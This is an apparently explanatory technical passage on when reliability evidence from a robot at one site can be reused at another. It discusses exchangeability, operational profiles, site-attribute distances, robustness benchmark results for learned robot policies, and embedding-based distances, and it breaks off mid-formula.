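# Judging when two robot deployment sites are similar enough to share evidence

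## What does it mean for two robot sites to share evidence?

Two sites share evidence when a robot's record at one supports a claim about the other. Many of the robots that now pick packages, carry shelves or clean floors run on learned control programs. Engineers generally cannot prove such a program correct before they use it, so they run the robot and count its failures. They do this at particular sites, each with its own layout, lighting, goods and staff. Anyone who wants to use the same robot at a new site has to decide how much of the old record still applies.

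Suppose a robot makes 3,000 picks at warehouse A without a failure. If each pick fails independently with the same probability p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^3000, or very nearly e^(−3000p). This chance drops to 5% when p equals ln 20 divided by 3,000, which is about 0.001. The engineers at A can therefore state a 95% upper bound of about one failure per thousand picks. Warehouse B has ordered the same robot, but it has not yet made any picks there. What can the engineers state about the failure rate at B?

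The calculation has no term for the warehouse, which matters only through the assumptions. *Toward a Formalism for Conservative Claims about the Dependability of Software-Based Systems* (Bishop, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2011) gives a standard example of the same reasoning. If a system handles 4,602 demands without failure, we can claim with 99% confidence that its probability of failure per demand is below 0.001, provided two conditions hold. Whoever judges the tests must report every failure and no false ones, and each demand must be as likely to come up in testing as in real use. At A, the second condition is met almost automatically, since the 3,000 picks were real use. At B, somebody has to argue that it holds, and Bishop and colleagues note that doubt about an assumption is generally harder to quantify than doubt that comes from a short test.

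*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) explains that, in the classical reading, "95%" means that if the failure rate were above the bound, the chance of seeing no failures would be at most 5%. This differs from a 95% probability that the rate is below the bound, which requires a Bayesian calculation that starts from a prior belief about the rate and updates it on the results. The two calculations nearly agree when the prior treats all rates as equally likely, but they can differ greatly under other priors. The paper also warns that the chance of failure may not be constant and independent, for instance because the maker keeps updating the system or because conditions change together. An engineer learns less from 3,000 picks off one pallet of identical boxes than from 3,000 independent picks.

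### Failures, hazards and harm

A *site* is a place where a robot works, including its layout, surfaces, lighting, objects, people and local procedures. The *source site* supplied the evidence, and the *target site* is where someone wants to apply it. The *policy* is the learned program that turns the robot's sensor readings into actions. If the maker retrains it between the source site and the target site, the target site receives a different policy and the question changes. A *demand* is one occasion when the robot must act correctly, such as one pick or one aisle crossing. The *failure rate* is the probability of failure per demand, or the number of failures per hour for continuous work. *Exposure* is the number of demands or hours observed.

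The word "failure" covers two things that can occur separately. A *task failure* is a job left undone, and a *hazardous failure* is behavior that could hurt someone. If a robot stops short of the shelf and waits for help, it has failed at its task without endangering anyone. A hazardous failure can also happen during a successful task, as when a robot swings its arm through a space where a worker might have stood and still delivers its load on time.

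Whether a robot's failure harms anyone also depends on who is nearby. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Unitree H1 humanoid robot that lost control during a test in July 2025 and damaged equipment. The same motion could have injured a technician standing where the equipment was. The paper also describes a self-driving taxi in San Francisco that misread its situation, began to pull over when it should have stayed still, and dragged a pedestrian along the street. On an empty street, the same maneuver would have hurt nobody, but the policy's behavior would have been just as bad. A site with few people can therefore go a long time without injuries even if its robots fail hazardously quite often, and its injury record can make the robots look safer than they would be at a busier site.

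The same statistics apply to both sorts of failure, but Zhao and colleagues note practical differences in how often the events occur, how low a bound one needs, and how easily anyone can observe them. Observation is a particular problem for robots. A dropped package stays visible on the floor, but an arm that sweeps through an empty walkway leaves no trace unless someone has set up a sensor to detect it. So 3,000 picks "without failure" may satisfy Bishop's first condition when the failures are drops but badly violate it when they are hazards.

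Easily counted events also cannot simply stand in for dangerous ones. Self-driving companies, for example, count disengagements, when control passes back to a human driver. Zhao and colleagues say it is wrong and potentially dangerous to treat a falling disengagement rate as a sign of safety, partly because a driver who has learned to trust the car may become worse at stepping in. Most published measurements of robots under changed conditions count task failures on a single test bench, and far fewer count hazardous failures across several working sites.

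### Exchangeability

Statisticians call the judgment that the engineers need to make about B a judgment of exchangeability. In *On the Probability Concept* (1933), the Italian mathematician Bruno de Finetti started from the conjectures that people make and act on every day, and in *La prévision* (1937) he built a theory of inference on exchangeability. Lindley and Novick (1981) give the clearest statement for present purposes in *The Role of Exchangeability in Inference*. They complain that standard methods concentrate on the data and tend to ignore the connection with the new case. They treat inference as the step from observed units to a further unit, and hold that exchangeability justifies that step.

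The units here are picks, and X₁, X₂, …, Xₙ record whether each one fails. The picks are exchangeable in X if the joint probability you assign to the results stays the same however the picks are reordered. You may not know how many picks will fail, but you have no reason to expect failures at some positions in the list more than at others. A further pick is exchangeable with the first n if all n + 1 are exchangeable together.

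De Finetti's theorem turns this symmetry into something one can compute with. If you would judge an endless run of such picks exchangeable, then your probability for any particular sequence with k failures in n picks must have the form

∫ θ^k (1 − θ)^(n−k) dF(θ).

This commits you to reasoning as if there were one fixed but unknown failure rate θ, with F describing your beliefs about it, and as if the picks were independent given θ. Only the number of failures matters, not their order. If you began by treating every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, then after 3,000 successes you would put the probability that the next pick fails at 1 in 3,002. If the engineers judge the first pick at B exchangeable with those at A, the same probability applies to that pick.

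Lindley and Novick also define a conditional form, which robot work needs more often. Let Y be a recorded feature of each unit. The units are exchangeable in X given Y if reshuffling units with the same value of Y makes no difference. For example, picks of clear plastic packages may be exchangeable with one another, and so may picks of cardboard boxes, even though the two kinds of pick are not exchangeable with each other.

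Exchangeability is a judgment based on what the engineers know, not a physical property of the warehouses. Any two warehouses differ in many ways. R. A. Fisher, whom Lindley and Novick quote, held that subgroups with different frequencies "must always exist", and that a probability statement requires that we be unable to tell them apart. Suppose the engineers judge picks at A and B exchangeable on Monday, then learn on Tuesday that B wraps its goods in shiny film, which they expect to interfere with the camera. Their judgment no longer holds, even though nothing at B has changed since Monday.

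Lindley and Novick use an invented trial of 80 patients to show that the data alone cannot settle the matter. Overall, 50% of the treated patients recover, compared with 40% of the untreated. Within each sex, however, the untreated do better, with recovery rates of 70% against 60% for men and 30% against 20% for women. For a new patient of unknown sex, they advise against the treatment. They then relabel the same numbers as a trial of white and black varieties of a plant, with high yield in place of recovery and tall or short growth in place of sex. Now they advise planting the white variety, which corresponds to the treatment, because the variety itself influences height. The advice changes because the analyst believes the numbers arose differently in the two cases.

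Exchangeability is a judgment, but it can still be criticized. An engineer who never asked about the shiny film has judged carelessly, and later tests of whether the sites agree may show that the judgment was wrong.

### Three claims of decreasing strength

The strongest assumption about A and B is that they have *the same failure rate*. This amounts to judging all picks exchangeable, whichever warehouse they come from. The bound of 0.001 then applies unchanged to B, and another 3,000 failure-free picks at B would halve it for both sites. But one systematic difference that affects picking is enough to make this assumption false.

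A more modest claim is that the sites have *the same rate within each demand class but a different mix* of classes. A demand class is a group of demands that the engineers treat as alike, such as all picks of transparent packages, and a site's *operational profile* is the share of each class in its work. Lindley and Novick give a medical example. A clinic has tested 100 patients for a disease, and 40% of those who tested positive had it. A new patient then arrives from another city. The doctor may well believe that the test reacts to sick and healthy people there just as it does at home, but that the disease is more common there. The doctor can then reuse the clinic's data on how the test reacts to sick and healthy people, but not the 40% figure, and must get the share of sick people in the other city from another source.

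A difference in the mix alone can reverse a comparison between two sites. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Simpson's Paradox* reproduces old death rates per 100,000 people for New York and Richmond. Richmond had the lower rate among white residents, 162 against 179, and among black residents, 332 against 560. But its overall rate was higher, 226 against 187, because black residents, who had the higher death rate in both cities, made up about 37% of its population and about 2% of New York's. Robots at one warehouse could likewise drop a smaller share of every class of package than robots at another and still drop a larger share overall.

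Someone who makes the claim about classes has to recalculate the bound for B's mix, and may find that A provides less evidence than it seemed to. If one pick in ten at A involved a transparent package, the 3,000 picks contain 300 of that class, and 300 clean picks give a bound of only about 0.01. The classes also have to be drawn carefully, because a class called "all other packages" may contain different packages at each site. Lindley and Novick describe a similar problem, in which a doctor trusts a test to react alike in two cities to people with a disease but not to people without it, since the second group may include people with another illness that is common in one city and rare in the other.

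The weakest claim is that the rates are *related but unequal*, for example that one site's rate is no higher than the other's. In *Proofs of Conservative Confidence Bounds on PFD, Using Claims of Improved Reliability*, Salako, Strigini and Zhao (2021) derive bounds on the probability of failure on demand (PFD) of a system B. The bounds apply when systems A and B have both run without failure and there is evidence that B is at least as reliable as A. An engineer might try a similar argument for one robot at two sites, with the second site in the role of system B, if the second site is clearly the easier place to work.

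A third claim, that the *sites* are exchangeable, needs no ordering. Two sites are exchangeable if, before we see their results, swapping their labels would change none of our expectations. Sites can meet this condition and still have quite different failure rates. The blog post *Understanding exchangeability in statistical modeling* (2022) quotes a 1972 comment in which the statistician Oscar Kempthorne asked whether it was realistic to treat schools as exchangeable when the records show that they differ widely. Such schools can still be exchangeable to someone who cannot say which is better. Once the records reveal which is which, Kempthorne's objection holds, and we have to condition on what the records contain. Exchangeability of sites is therefore a weaker assumption than exchangeability of picks, so 3,000 clean picks at A still raise our hopes for B, but less than they do for A. This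 claim leads to statistical models that borrow some evidence across sites.

### Similar for which robot, and for which failure?

Exchangeability always refers to a particular quantity. Lindley and Novick stress that the same units may be exchangeable in X but not in Y, which is one reason they prefer exchangeability to the looser idea of units belonging to one "population". For robots, the claim that sites A and B are similar is therefore incomplete until it specifies the quantity being compared.

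Suppose sites A and B handle the same goods from the same shelves under the same lighting. At A the robots have the aisles to themselves, while at B they share them with people on foot, and one aisle ends in a blind corner. The sites may match very closely for dropped packages, but the people and the blind corner make them different for collisions. Exposure to collisions also has to be counted in crossings rather than picks, because a crossing is what creates the opportunity for a collision. If the robot at A was bolted to the floor, its 3,000 picks included no crossings, so they give no information about collisions, even at A.

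Whether two sites are similar also depends on the policy. Sunlight through a skylight at B may swamp an infrared depth camera but not affect a gripper that works by touch. Two sites can therefore be alike for one robot and very different for another, and a comparison made for last year's policy may need redoing for this year's.

### Two ways to be wrong

The engineers can err by sharing evidence they should have kept separate or by rejecting evidence they could have used. How serious each error is depends heavily on the type of failure.

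For task failures, both errors tend to have minor consequences. Suppose the robot makes 500 picks an hour. If the engineers apply A's bound of 0.001 to B and the true rate there is 0.01, the robot drops about five items an hour when they expected at most one every two hours, and someone notices within a few hours. If they refuse the evidence from A, they can collect 3,000 fresh picks at B in six hours. Rerunning the test therefore seems more sensible than a long argument about whether the sites are similar.

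Showing that a robot has fewer than one hazardous failure per million robot-hours takes far more testing. By the same arithmetic, 95% confidence requires about three million hours without a failure, or nearly three and a half years for a hundred robots running day and night. Requiring this at every site would in effect forbid the robot. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, judge that repeating substantial operational testing for each new version or new use of a self-driving vehicle "seems unaffordable". If the robot is safer than the work it would replace, people also keep getting hurt by that work while the testing is repeated.

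Zhao and colleagues calculate how prior confidence in the safety of self-driving cars changes the number of test miles needed. To show with 95% confidence that the cars cause no more deaths per mile than human drivers in the United States, someone with no prior knowledge needs 275 million miles without a fatality. Someone who is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers needs 69 million, even on the most pessimistic reading of their belief. Someone who is only 10% confident needs 476 million, which is more than with no prior knowledge. Evidence from another site could supply this kind of confidence, but it would reduce the miles needed only if it were strong and applied to the new site.

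If the evidence does not apply at B, the mistake can stay hidden for a long time. Suppose the true rate of hazardous failures at B is ten times the claimed limit. A hundred robots would then run for about six weeks, on average, before the first such failure, and longer before one that happened near a person. Until then, the clean record at B would seem to confirm the judgment that the sites were alike, and a worker's injury might be the first clear sign that the judgment was wrong.

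## Which site attributes are compared, and which of them change failure rates?

Before B has any results of its own, the engineers can only compare what they know about the two sites. Lindley and Novick's conditional form of exchangeability treats picks with the same recorded feature Y as alike, but it doesn't specify what Y should contain. A *site attribute* is a recorded property of a site, such as its light level, floor type, object catalog or the number of people passing. An engineer could record hundreds of them, but only a few will determine whether the robot works, and the engineer has to identify those few before the robot fails.

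### Describing a site

*Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions* (2025), published by the standards organization ASTM International, can serve as a form for part of a site comparison. It lists eight conditions that can affect how a robot performs: lighting, emissions from external sensors, temperature, humidity, electrical interference, air quality, ground surface and boundaries. An earlier edition, *Standard Practice for Documenting Environmental Conditions for Utilization with A-UGV Test Methods* (2019), covered only automatic and autonomous ground vehicles, while the 2025 edition covers robotic systems generally, including robot arms.

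Each condition is divided into items that someone can measure or tick. In the 2019 edition, light has five levels: dark (up to 1 lux), dim (2 to 99), office light (100 to 1,000), spotlights (1,001 to 9,999) and full sunlight (10,000 and above). The form also has a field for the direction of the light, since sun shining straight into a sensor is a different problem from sun on the floor. "External emission" means light or laser pulses from other machines, such as another robot's depth camera or the warning lamp on a forklift. Ground surface covers slope, flatness, softness, dust, holes and bumps. Boundaries include ordinary walls, glass, wire mesh, racking, painted lines and "negative obstacles" such as the edge of a loading dock.

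ASTM also distinguishes static conditions from those that change over time or between areas, and recommends a separate form for each distinct set of conditions. A warehouse with a cold store and a sunlit dock would need at least two forms. If site A is such a warehouse, 3,000 picks made in its cold store are weak evidence of how the robot would perform at its dock, even though both are in the same building.

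The practice is meant to let people repeat a test and compare the results. It does not define how similar two sites must be before they can share evidence, and its eight conditions leave out the object catalog, human traffic and local procedures. The form would not include the shiny film on the goods, the people in the aisles, or the fact that staff at A wipe the camera at every shift change while nobody at B does.

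Makers of self-driving vehicles use a broader description, the *operational design domain*, which is the stated set of conditions a vehicle is designed to work in. For road vehicles, the international standard ISO 34503 sorts these conditions into scenery, environmental conditions and dynamic elements, which include other traffic. A warehouse version could list people and forklifts as dynamic elements. But an operational design domain sets only the outer limits. If a robot's domain is "up to 1,000 lux and up to 100 people an hour", an empty, dim warehouse and a bright, crowded one both fall inside it, and the robot may fail far more often in one than in the other.

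*A Taxonomy for Evaluating Generalist Robot Manipulation Policies* (2025) presents STAR-Gen, which classifies changes by how they affect a robot's policy. It applies to policies that take camera images and a verbal instruction as input and output movements. A change is visual if it alters the images, semantic if it alters the meaning of the instruction, and behavioral if it alters the movements the robot has to make. One change can be several of these at once. New wallpaper is only a visual change, but a higher table is both visual and behavioral because it alters the images and how the robot has to reach. In RoboART, another set of robot tests, table height mattered far more than the presence of a bystander. STAR-Gen divides the three categories into finer axes, and the paper's two case studies covered 14 of these axes in more than 1,600 trials on real robots.

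The two kinds of list complement each other. Somebody who has never seen the robot can fill in ASTM's form. STAR-Gen's categories require some knowledge of the policy, but they prompt the assessor to ask whether the robot would have to *move* differently at B, which a survey of the building can easily miss.

### From a list to a score

The simplest way to compare two completed lists is to set a tolerance for each attribute and call the sites similar if every difference falls within it. Anyone can follow this rule, and a single serious mismatch is enough to stop the transfer. But the rule becomes very strict as the list grows. With 20 attributes and an independent 90% chance of matching on each, only about 12% of candidate sites will match on all of them. Engineers can widen the tolerances, but then they may miss real differences. For example, two warehouses lit at 150 lux and 950 lux are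 on the same ASTM level.

The alternative is to add the differences up. In 1971 the statistician John Gower proposed a measure for data that mix numbers with categories. In its distance form, with weights, it is

D = (w₁d₁ + w₂d₂ + … + wₙdₙ) / (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₙ).

For a numerical attribute, d is the difference between the two sites divided by the range of that attribute across all the sites being compared. For a category, d is 0 if the sites agree and 1 if they don't. D therefore lies between 0 and 1, and is 0 when the sites match on every attribute. The weights w express how much each attribute matters.

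The table gives invented figures for warehouses A and B. "Camera offset" is the distance between the robot's wrist camera and its position in the manufacturer's drawings. Each of the last four columns is a possible set of weights.

| Attribute | A | B | Range | d | Equal weights | Picking, policy 1 | Picking, policy 2 | Collisions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Light at the shelf | 300 lux | 900 lux | 1,000 lux | 0.6 | 1 | 1 | 6 | 1 |
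| Temperature | 18 °C | 21 °C | 30 °C | 0.1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Floor | polished concrete | polished concrete | (category) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Transparent packages | 10% | 16% | 30 points | 0.2 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| Camera offset | 0.5 cm | 1.0 cm | 5 cm | 0.1 | 1 | 6 | 2 | 0 |
| People passing per hour | 0 | 40 | 50 | 0.8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 6 |
| **Distance D** | | | | | **0.30** | **0.18** | **0.42** | **0.54** |

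Suppose the engineers agree to share evidence when D is below 0.35. With equal weights, the sites pass. They pass by a wider margin for picks under policy 1, which handles most lighting but depends on its camera being in the right place. They fail for policy 2, which is sensitive to light, and by a wide margin for collisions. The warehouses are the same in every column. A comparison by ASTM level would have found no difference between them in light, temperature or floor.

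The range also acts as a weight, though a less visible one. Adding a sunlit loading yard to the list of sites might increase the range for light to 10,000 lux. The difference in light between A and B would then shrink from 0.6 to 0.06, and D for policy 2 would fall from 0.42 to about 0.10. The two sites would now pass, even though neither has changed.

Averaging can also understate a serious difference. If B has a glass wall that the robot cannot see, and wall type is one of 30 equally weighted attributes, the wall adds only 0.03 to D. It seems sensible to set strict tolerances for the few attributes that could ruin the transfer on their own, and to use a distance for the rest.

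An attribute's weight should reflect how much the failure rate changes when that attribute changes. Researchers can measure this by changing one attribute at a time and keeping everything else fixed.

### Changing one thing at a time in simulation

*RoboLab* (Yang, Dagli and colleagues, 2026) tested in simulation how changes to a scene affect success, using policies trained on recordings of a real robot. In two easy tasks that involve putting a banana in a bowl, it varied the lighting, background, table texture, object positions and camera positions. It reports that new backgrounds and table textures lowered success by less than 5%, and that success stayed between 90% and 100% under altered lighting, even when the brightness changed 500-fold.

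Camera position mattered far more. The researchers shifted the cameras at random and estimated which displacements were typical of successful trials. Successes clustered tightly around the normal position of the camera on the robot's wrist, while the external camera could move further without causing the task to fail. The strongest policy, π0.5 from the company Physical Intelligence, succeeded in 85% of trials with the external camera displaced and 60% with the wrist camera displaced.

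The description of a site has to include measurements of the robot as installed there, as well as of the building. Technicians at two warehouses may mount a wrist camera slightly differently, or a knock may shift it, and a survey of walls and floors would not record the difference.

The small effects may not be reliable. On the full benchmark of 120 tasks, π0.5 succeeded in only 28% of trials, and the next best policy in 15.5%. If a policy never completes a task, poor lighting cannot lower its success rate, so lighting will look harmless. The two easy tasks avoid this problem for π0.5, but results on them are weak evidence of how lighting would affect harder tasks. The samples are also small. Yang and colleagues calculate that ten trials at a success rate near 90% give an uncertainty of about 19 percentage points either way, which is much more than the effect they report for backgrounds.

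A 5% effect is small for a research benchmark but large for A, where the engineers claim at most one failure per thousand picks. If a new background caused five extra failures per hundred picks, the failure rate would be about fifty times what they claim.

*LIBERO-Plus* (2025) covers more factors and many more policies. It takes LIBERO, a widely used set of simulated tabletop tasks, and varies seven factors: camera viewpoint, the arm's starting position, the wording of the instruction, lighting, background, image noise and object layout. *LoopVLA* (2026) describes these as ranging from low-level visual changes, such as noise, to changes in the scene's arrangement.

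Researchers have since run the same tests on newer policies. The next table gives the success rates, in percent, of two older policies, OpenVLA and OpenVLA-OFT, and three newer ones. ABot-M0 comes from *RoboSeed* (2026), ΔWAM from *ΔWAM* (2026) and MCF-Proto from *Beyond World-Frame Action Heads* (2026).

| Policy | Camera | Arm start | Lighting | Background |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 0.8 | 3.5 | 8.1 | 34.8 |
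| OpenVLA-OFT | 56.4 | 31.9 | 88.7 | 93.3 |
| ABot-M0 | 65.7 | 60.8 | 94.9 | 94.1 |
| ΔWAM | 60.9 | 96.2 | 86.8 | 94.1 |
| MCF-Proto | 69.7 | 66.0 | 98.3 | 93.3 |

Except for OpenVLA, which fails at nearly everything, the policies perform fairly well under new lighting and backgrounds but badly when the camera is moved. The difference is largest for w²VLA, the policy in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026). Changes in lighting, background and noise each lowered its success rate by less than two points, while a changed camera pose lowered it from 88.6% to 9.8%.

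The arm's starting position was the hardest of the four factors for OpenVLA-OFT and the easiest for ΔWAM. Rearranging the objects lowered ΔWAM's success rate to 58.4%, but MCF-Proto still reached 82.1%. In 2023, Xie and colleagues ranked such factors by difficulty and found the same order in simulation and on a real robot. The rankings for the newer policies still partly match on the hardest and easiest factors, but not on those in between.

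*RoboSeed* cautions that the categories differ in how severe the changes are and in what they contain. The camera tests may look harder because the benchmark's designers moved the camera a long way and changed the lighting only a little, and there is no common scale for comparing centimeters with lux. An engineer comparing A and B needs to know how the specific difference between them, say half a centimeter of camera offset, affects the failure rate, and an average over a benchmark's camera moves doesn't show that.

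Failure rates need not rise in proportion to the difference between sites, either. In RoboLab, π0.5 succeeded in 95% of trials when objects lay up to 10 cm or up to 20 cm from their usual places, but in 62.5% when they lay up to 30 cm away. Gower's distance would count the step from 20 to 30 cm the same as the step from 0 to 10 cm.

### The same tests on real robots

Zhang, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *ROBOSNAP*, ran single-factor tests on real robots, with ten tasks in four settings and 30 trials per task. They compared two versions of π0.5, one trained on these tasks with only real demonstrations and the other with a mix of real demonstrations and examples generated in simulated copies of the same scenes, some with added variation. The average success rates, in percent, were as follows.

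| Change | Real data only | Mixed data |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32.7 | 41.7 |
| Background objects | 29.0 | 39.0 |
| Lighting | 26.3 | 37.3 |
| Table texture | 25.7 | 35.0 |
| Object position (up to 10 cm) | 16.7 | 33.0 |
| Camera position | 13.3 | 31.7 |
| Arm's starting position | 5.7 | 23.3 |

As in simulation, performance fell a lot when the geometry changed and only a little when the appearance changed. Each average comes from 300 trials, so chance alone could produce a gap of about seven points between two averages. The results for background, lighting and texture could therefore reflect a modest effect or none. The losses from moving the objects, the camera or the arm are too large to be explained by chance, at least for the version that used only real data.

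Real tests can also be much harsher than simulated ones. In *RoboAug*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested a fairly simple policy called ACT with new backgrounds. It succeeded in 74.5% of trials on the simulated LIBERO-Plus benchmark, but in only 21% and 17% on two real robots. The tasks differed, so we can't attribute the whole gap to the simulator. Still, an engineer who based the weight for "background" on the simulated figure would have had little warning of the low success rates on real robots.

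### Weights belong to one policy and its training

Zhang and colleagues tested two versions of π0.5 on the same tasks and under the same changes. The versions differed only in their training data. Moving the camera eliminated 59% of the successes of the version trained only on real data and 24% of those of the version trained on mixed data. Changing the arm's starting position eliminated 83% and 44%, respectively. The correct weight for camera position therefore depends on how π0.5 was trained, and it no longer holds once the maker retrains the policy.

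The effect of an attribute can vary even more between policies. RoboLab found that policies were robust to lighting. That fits π0.5 well and π0-FAST reasonably well, although π0-FAST's success rate dropped to 70% in dim light, but it doesn't fit π0, an earlier policy from the same family. π0 succeeded in 70% of trials in dim light, in 7% when the light changed color, and in none with strong shadows or overexposure. Lighting may therefore be the most important attribute to compare for a warehouse that runs π0, and among the least important for one that runs π0.5.

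Two variants of the same model can perform very differently when one site attribute changes and almost identically when another does. In *LIBERO-Plus*, one variant of OpenVLA-OFT succeeded in 56.4% of trials after camera changes and another in 10.4%. Both had success rates between 93% and 94% with new backgrounds, so testing only backgrounds would have made them look interchangeable.

Published results are therefore more useful for choosing which attributes to test than for setting their weights. They give good reason to check the camera mounting and the reach to the shelf first. The weights should come from tests of the policy that will run at B.

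### Attributes in combination

Gower's distance adds up one term per attribute, which makes sense only if the attributes' effects are also roughly additive. Evidence suggests that they often aren't.

Wang and colleagues tested combinations of changes on real robots. On a UR-5e arm, the plain ACT policy succeeded in 21% of trials with unfamiliar backgrounds, 22% with ten irrelevant objects on the table, and 24% with both. If each change removed a fixed number of successes, the combination should have been worse than either alone. One possible explanation is that once one change prevents the policy from locating its target, the other does no further harm.

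A test that also varied the lighting lowered the success rate to 9%. On a second robot, from AgileX, the same four tests gave 17%, 16%, 18% and 16%, so adding the third factor made hardly any difference. The three-factor test used fewer backgrounds and only three irrelevant objects, so these results don't cleanly measure how the factors combine. The researchers' improved policy did better on the AgileX robot with three factors (60%) than with two (46%), presumably because the table was less cluttered. The number of attributes on which two sites differ is therefore a poor guide to how hard the new site will be.

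A formula makes the problem easier to see. Kim (2026), in *ROBOGATE*, simulated 20,000 attempts by a robot arm to pick up and place objects, and varied their friction μ and their mass m in kilograms, among other things. The evidence is fairly weak, since this is a single-author preprint from a company with its own testing tool to promote, and the arm followed a fixed script instead of a learned policy. Kim fitted this equation for the probability p of success:

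ln(p / (1 − p)) = −1.469 + 3.691μ − 0.419m − 1.400μm.

The last term describes how friction and mass interact. For a light object with good grip (m = 0.1, μ = 0.9), the equation gives a success rate of 84%. If only the friction falls, to 0.3, success drops by 45 points to 39%. If only the mass rises, to 1 kg, it drops by 30 points to 54%. An engineer who measured these two effects separately and added them would expect 9% for a heavy, slippery object, but the equation gives 23%.

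Kim writes that low friction and high mass together are worse than either alone would predict, but the fitted equation implies the opposite. Extra mass raises the failure rate more when the grip is good, because a gripper that already drops slippery objects has a failure rate with less room to rise.

The error can also go in the more dangerous direction. Suppose a mobile robot travels at 1.5 m/s and takes 0.3 seconds to react. It needs about 0.64 m to stop on a dry floor with a friction coefficient of 0.6, and about 1.02 m on a wet floor with a coefficient of 0.2. In an open aisle, where it sees people from 5 m away, it stops in time on either floor. At a blind corner, where a person comes into view 0.8 m away, it stops in time only if the floor is dry. Testing a wet floor in the open aisle and a dry floor at the blind corner would produce no collisions, so both attributes would get a weight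 near zero, even though the robot would hit someone at a blind corner with a wet floor.

The experiments described so far all used robot arms at tables, so they cannot show how much weight to give attributes like these. ASTM explains why floors and external emitters might affect a vehicle. For example, the floor alters traction and stability, and light from other machines can disturb the vehicle's sensors. These are good reasons to record an attribute, but they do not show how much it changes failure rates.

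### Attributes that look the same

Object weight can change a robot's failure rate, but photographs may not show it. In Kim's simulation, one of the arms succeeded in 21% of its attempts with objects of around 1.1 kg and in 7% with objects of around 2 kg. If site A ships paper tissues and site B ships tins in the same cartons, photographs of the two sites will look alike.

Whether a hidden attribute matters depends on the hardware as well as the policy. Kim's first arm had a two-fingered gripper, and about 27% of its failures came from losing its grip on the object. A second arm, with a suction gripper, never lost its grip. Kim attributes this to suction being insensitive to friction and mass. That is plausible for friction, but Kim did not test it by varying friction for the suction gripper. Mass still affected the second arm, which also succeeded in fewer than a third of its attempts with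 objects of about a kilogram or more.

Zhang and colleagues build simulated copies of sites from a single photograph. They list as a limitation that their system infers friction and mass from a vision-language model's general knowledge instead of measuring them. A simulated copy of the target site, B, might therefore have the right cartons in the right places and still give the wrong rate of drops.

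The same problem arises with floors. The 2019 edition of ASTM's practice has three friction classes, and the middle one includes polished concrete, steel plates and packed dirt. Two warehouses could share that class and still differ noticeably in how far a robot slides. ASTM refers anyone who needs more precision to a separate test method for floor friction. ASTM's list of floor features to record also includes dips that the vehicle's sensors cannot detect. Most of these attributes are easy to measure once somebody has thought of them. The engineers can weigh a sample of the goods and test the floor with a friction meter.

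A list of site attributes may leave out some differences. Kim fine-tuned a learned policy, GR00T N1.6, on a set of LIBERO tasks, where it then succeeded in 97.65% of trials. The same policy failed in all 68 picking scenarios in a different simulator. Kim attributes the failures to differences in rendering, physics and scene details. A scripted controller completed all 68 scenarios, which he takes to rule out a fault in the test set-up. But a scripted controller might not reveal a fault in how the learned policy received its images or how the software converted its outputs into movements. Another version of GR00T N1.6 had a 7.2% success rate in RoboLab, which runs on the same simulator. The failures might be a real effect of many small unrecorded differences, or they might be partly due to a mistake, and one experiment isn't enough to tell which.

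### Attributes for hazardous failures

Nearly all these figures count unfinished tasks. Wang and colleagues state that their results do not establish that a policy is safe to deploy. There are signs that the attributes that cause task failures can differ from those that cause hazardous ones.

Kim tested seven learned policies in the 68 scenarios, and all seven failed every task. SmolVLA collided with something in 66 scenarios, while OpenVLA missed the object every time but never hit anything else. The two policies have the same task failure rate, but somebody standing nearby would see a large difference between them. A site attribute could likewise turn harmless misses into collisions without changing the success rate.

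In the simulated picking tests, the arm succeeded more often as friction rose, but the most common type of remaining failure changed from running out of time to hitting something. Collisions did not necessarily become more frequent overall. But an engineer who weighted friction by its effect on completed picks would treat a grippier object as simply better, and would have no reason to look at what the arm hits when it fails.

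Engineers will often have no measured weights for human traffic, sightlines and braking distance, so they will have to reason from the physics of the robot, as in the blind corner example. It then seems safer to treat these attributes as strict tolerances that site B has to meet, because in a weighted average, a close match on temperature and packaging could offset forty people an hour walking through the robot's path.

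## How are sites compared through embeddings of their sensor data?

The robot's camera images would show the shiny film at B even if nobody had listed it as a site attribute. Engineers can therefore also compare sites through *embeddings*, which are lists of numbers that a neural network computes from sensor readings. They can then compare two readings by the distance between their embeddings.

### From frames to points

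The engineers record a sample of camera images or lidar scans at each site. They pass every frame through the same network, with its weights fixed, and usually take the numbers from one of its last layers. *Predicting with Confidence on Unseen Distributions* (Guillory, Shankar and colleagues, 2021) compares sets of images using the layer just before the output. If that layer holds 512 numbers, each frame becomes a point in 512-dimensional space. The frames from site A form one cloud of points and the frames from site B form another, and a formula gives a single distance between the two clouds.

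To keep the arithmetic short, suppose the network outputs only two numbers per frame. Four frames from site A are at (5, 0), (0, 5), (−5, 0) and (0, −5), and four from site B are at (3, 4), (−4, 3), (−3, −4) and (4, −3). The two sites' points alternate around a circle of radius 5. Four common distance measures give very different values for these points.

### Four distances

The *Fréchet distance* compares the average position and the spread of the two clouds. Konz, Osuala and colleagues (2024), in *Fréchet Radiomic Distance (FRD)*, give a formula equivalent to

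d² = |μ_A − μ_B|² + tr(Σ_A + Σ_B − 2(Σ_A Σ_B)^½).

Here μ is the mean point of a cloud, Σ is its covariance matrix, which describes how widely the points spread in each direction, and tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. If B's cloud were A's cloud shifted by 3 units, d would be 3. The main weakness of this distance is that it assumes each cloud is Gaussian, a single bell-shaped cluster. In the example, both clouds have their mean at (0, 0) and the same variance in every direction, so d is 0 even though no frame from B coincides with one from A. The covariance matrix also takes many frames to estimate because it has 131,328 distinct entries in 512 dimensions.

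*Maximum mean discrepancy*, or MMD, compares the similarity of frames within each site with their similarity across sites. The formula appears in Madan, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *Benchmarking Out-of-Distribution Generalization Capabilities of DNN-based Encoding Models*, a study of models that predict the activity of neurons in monkeys, and it works for robot images too:

MMD² = mean K(a, a′) + mean K(b, b′) − 2 × mean K(a, b).

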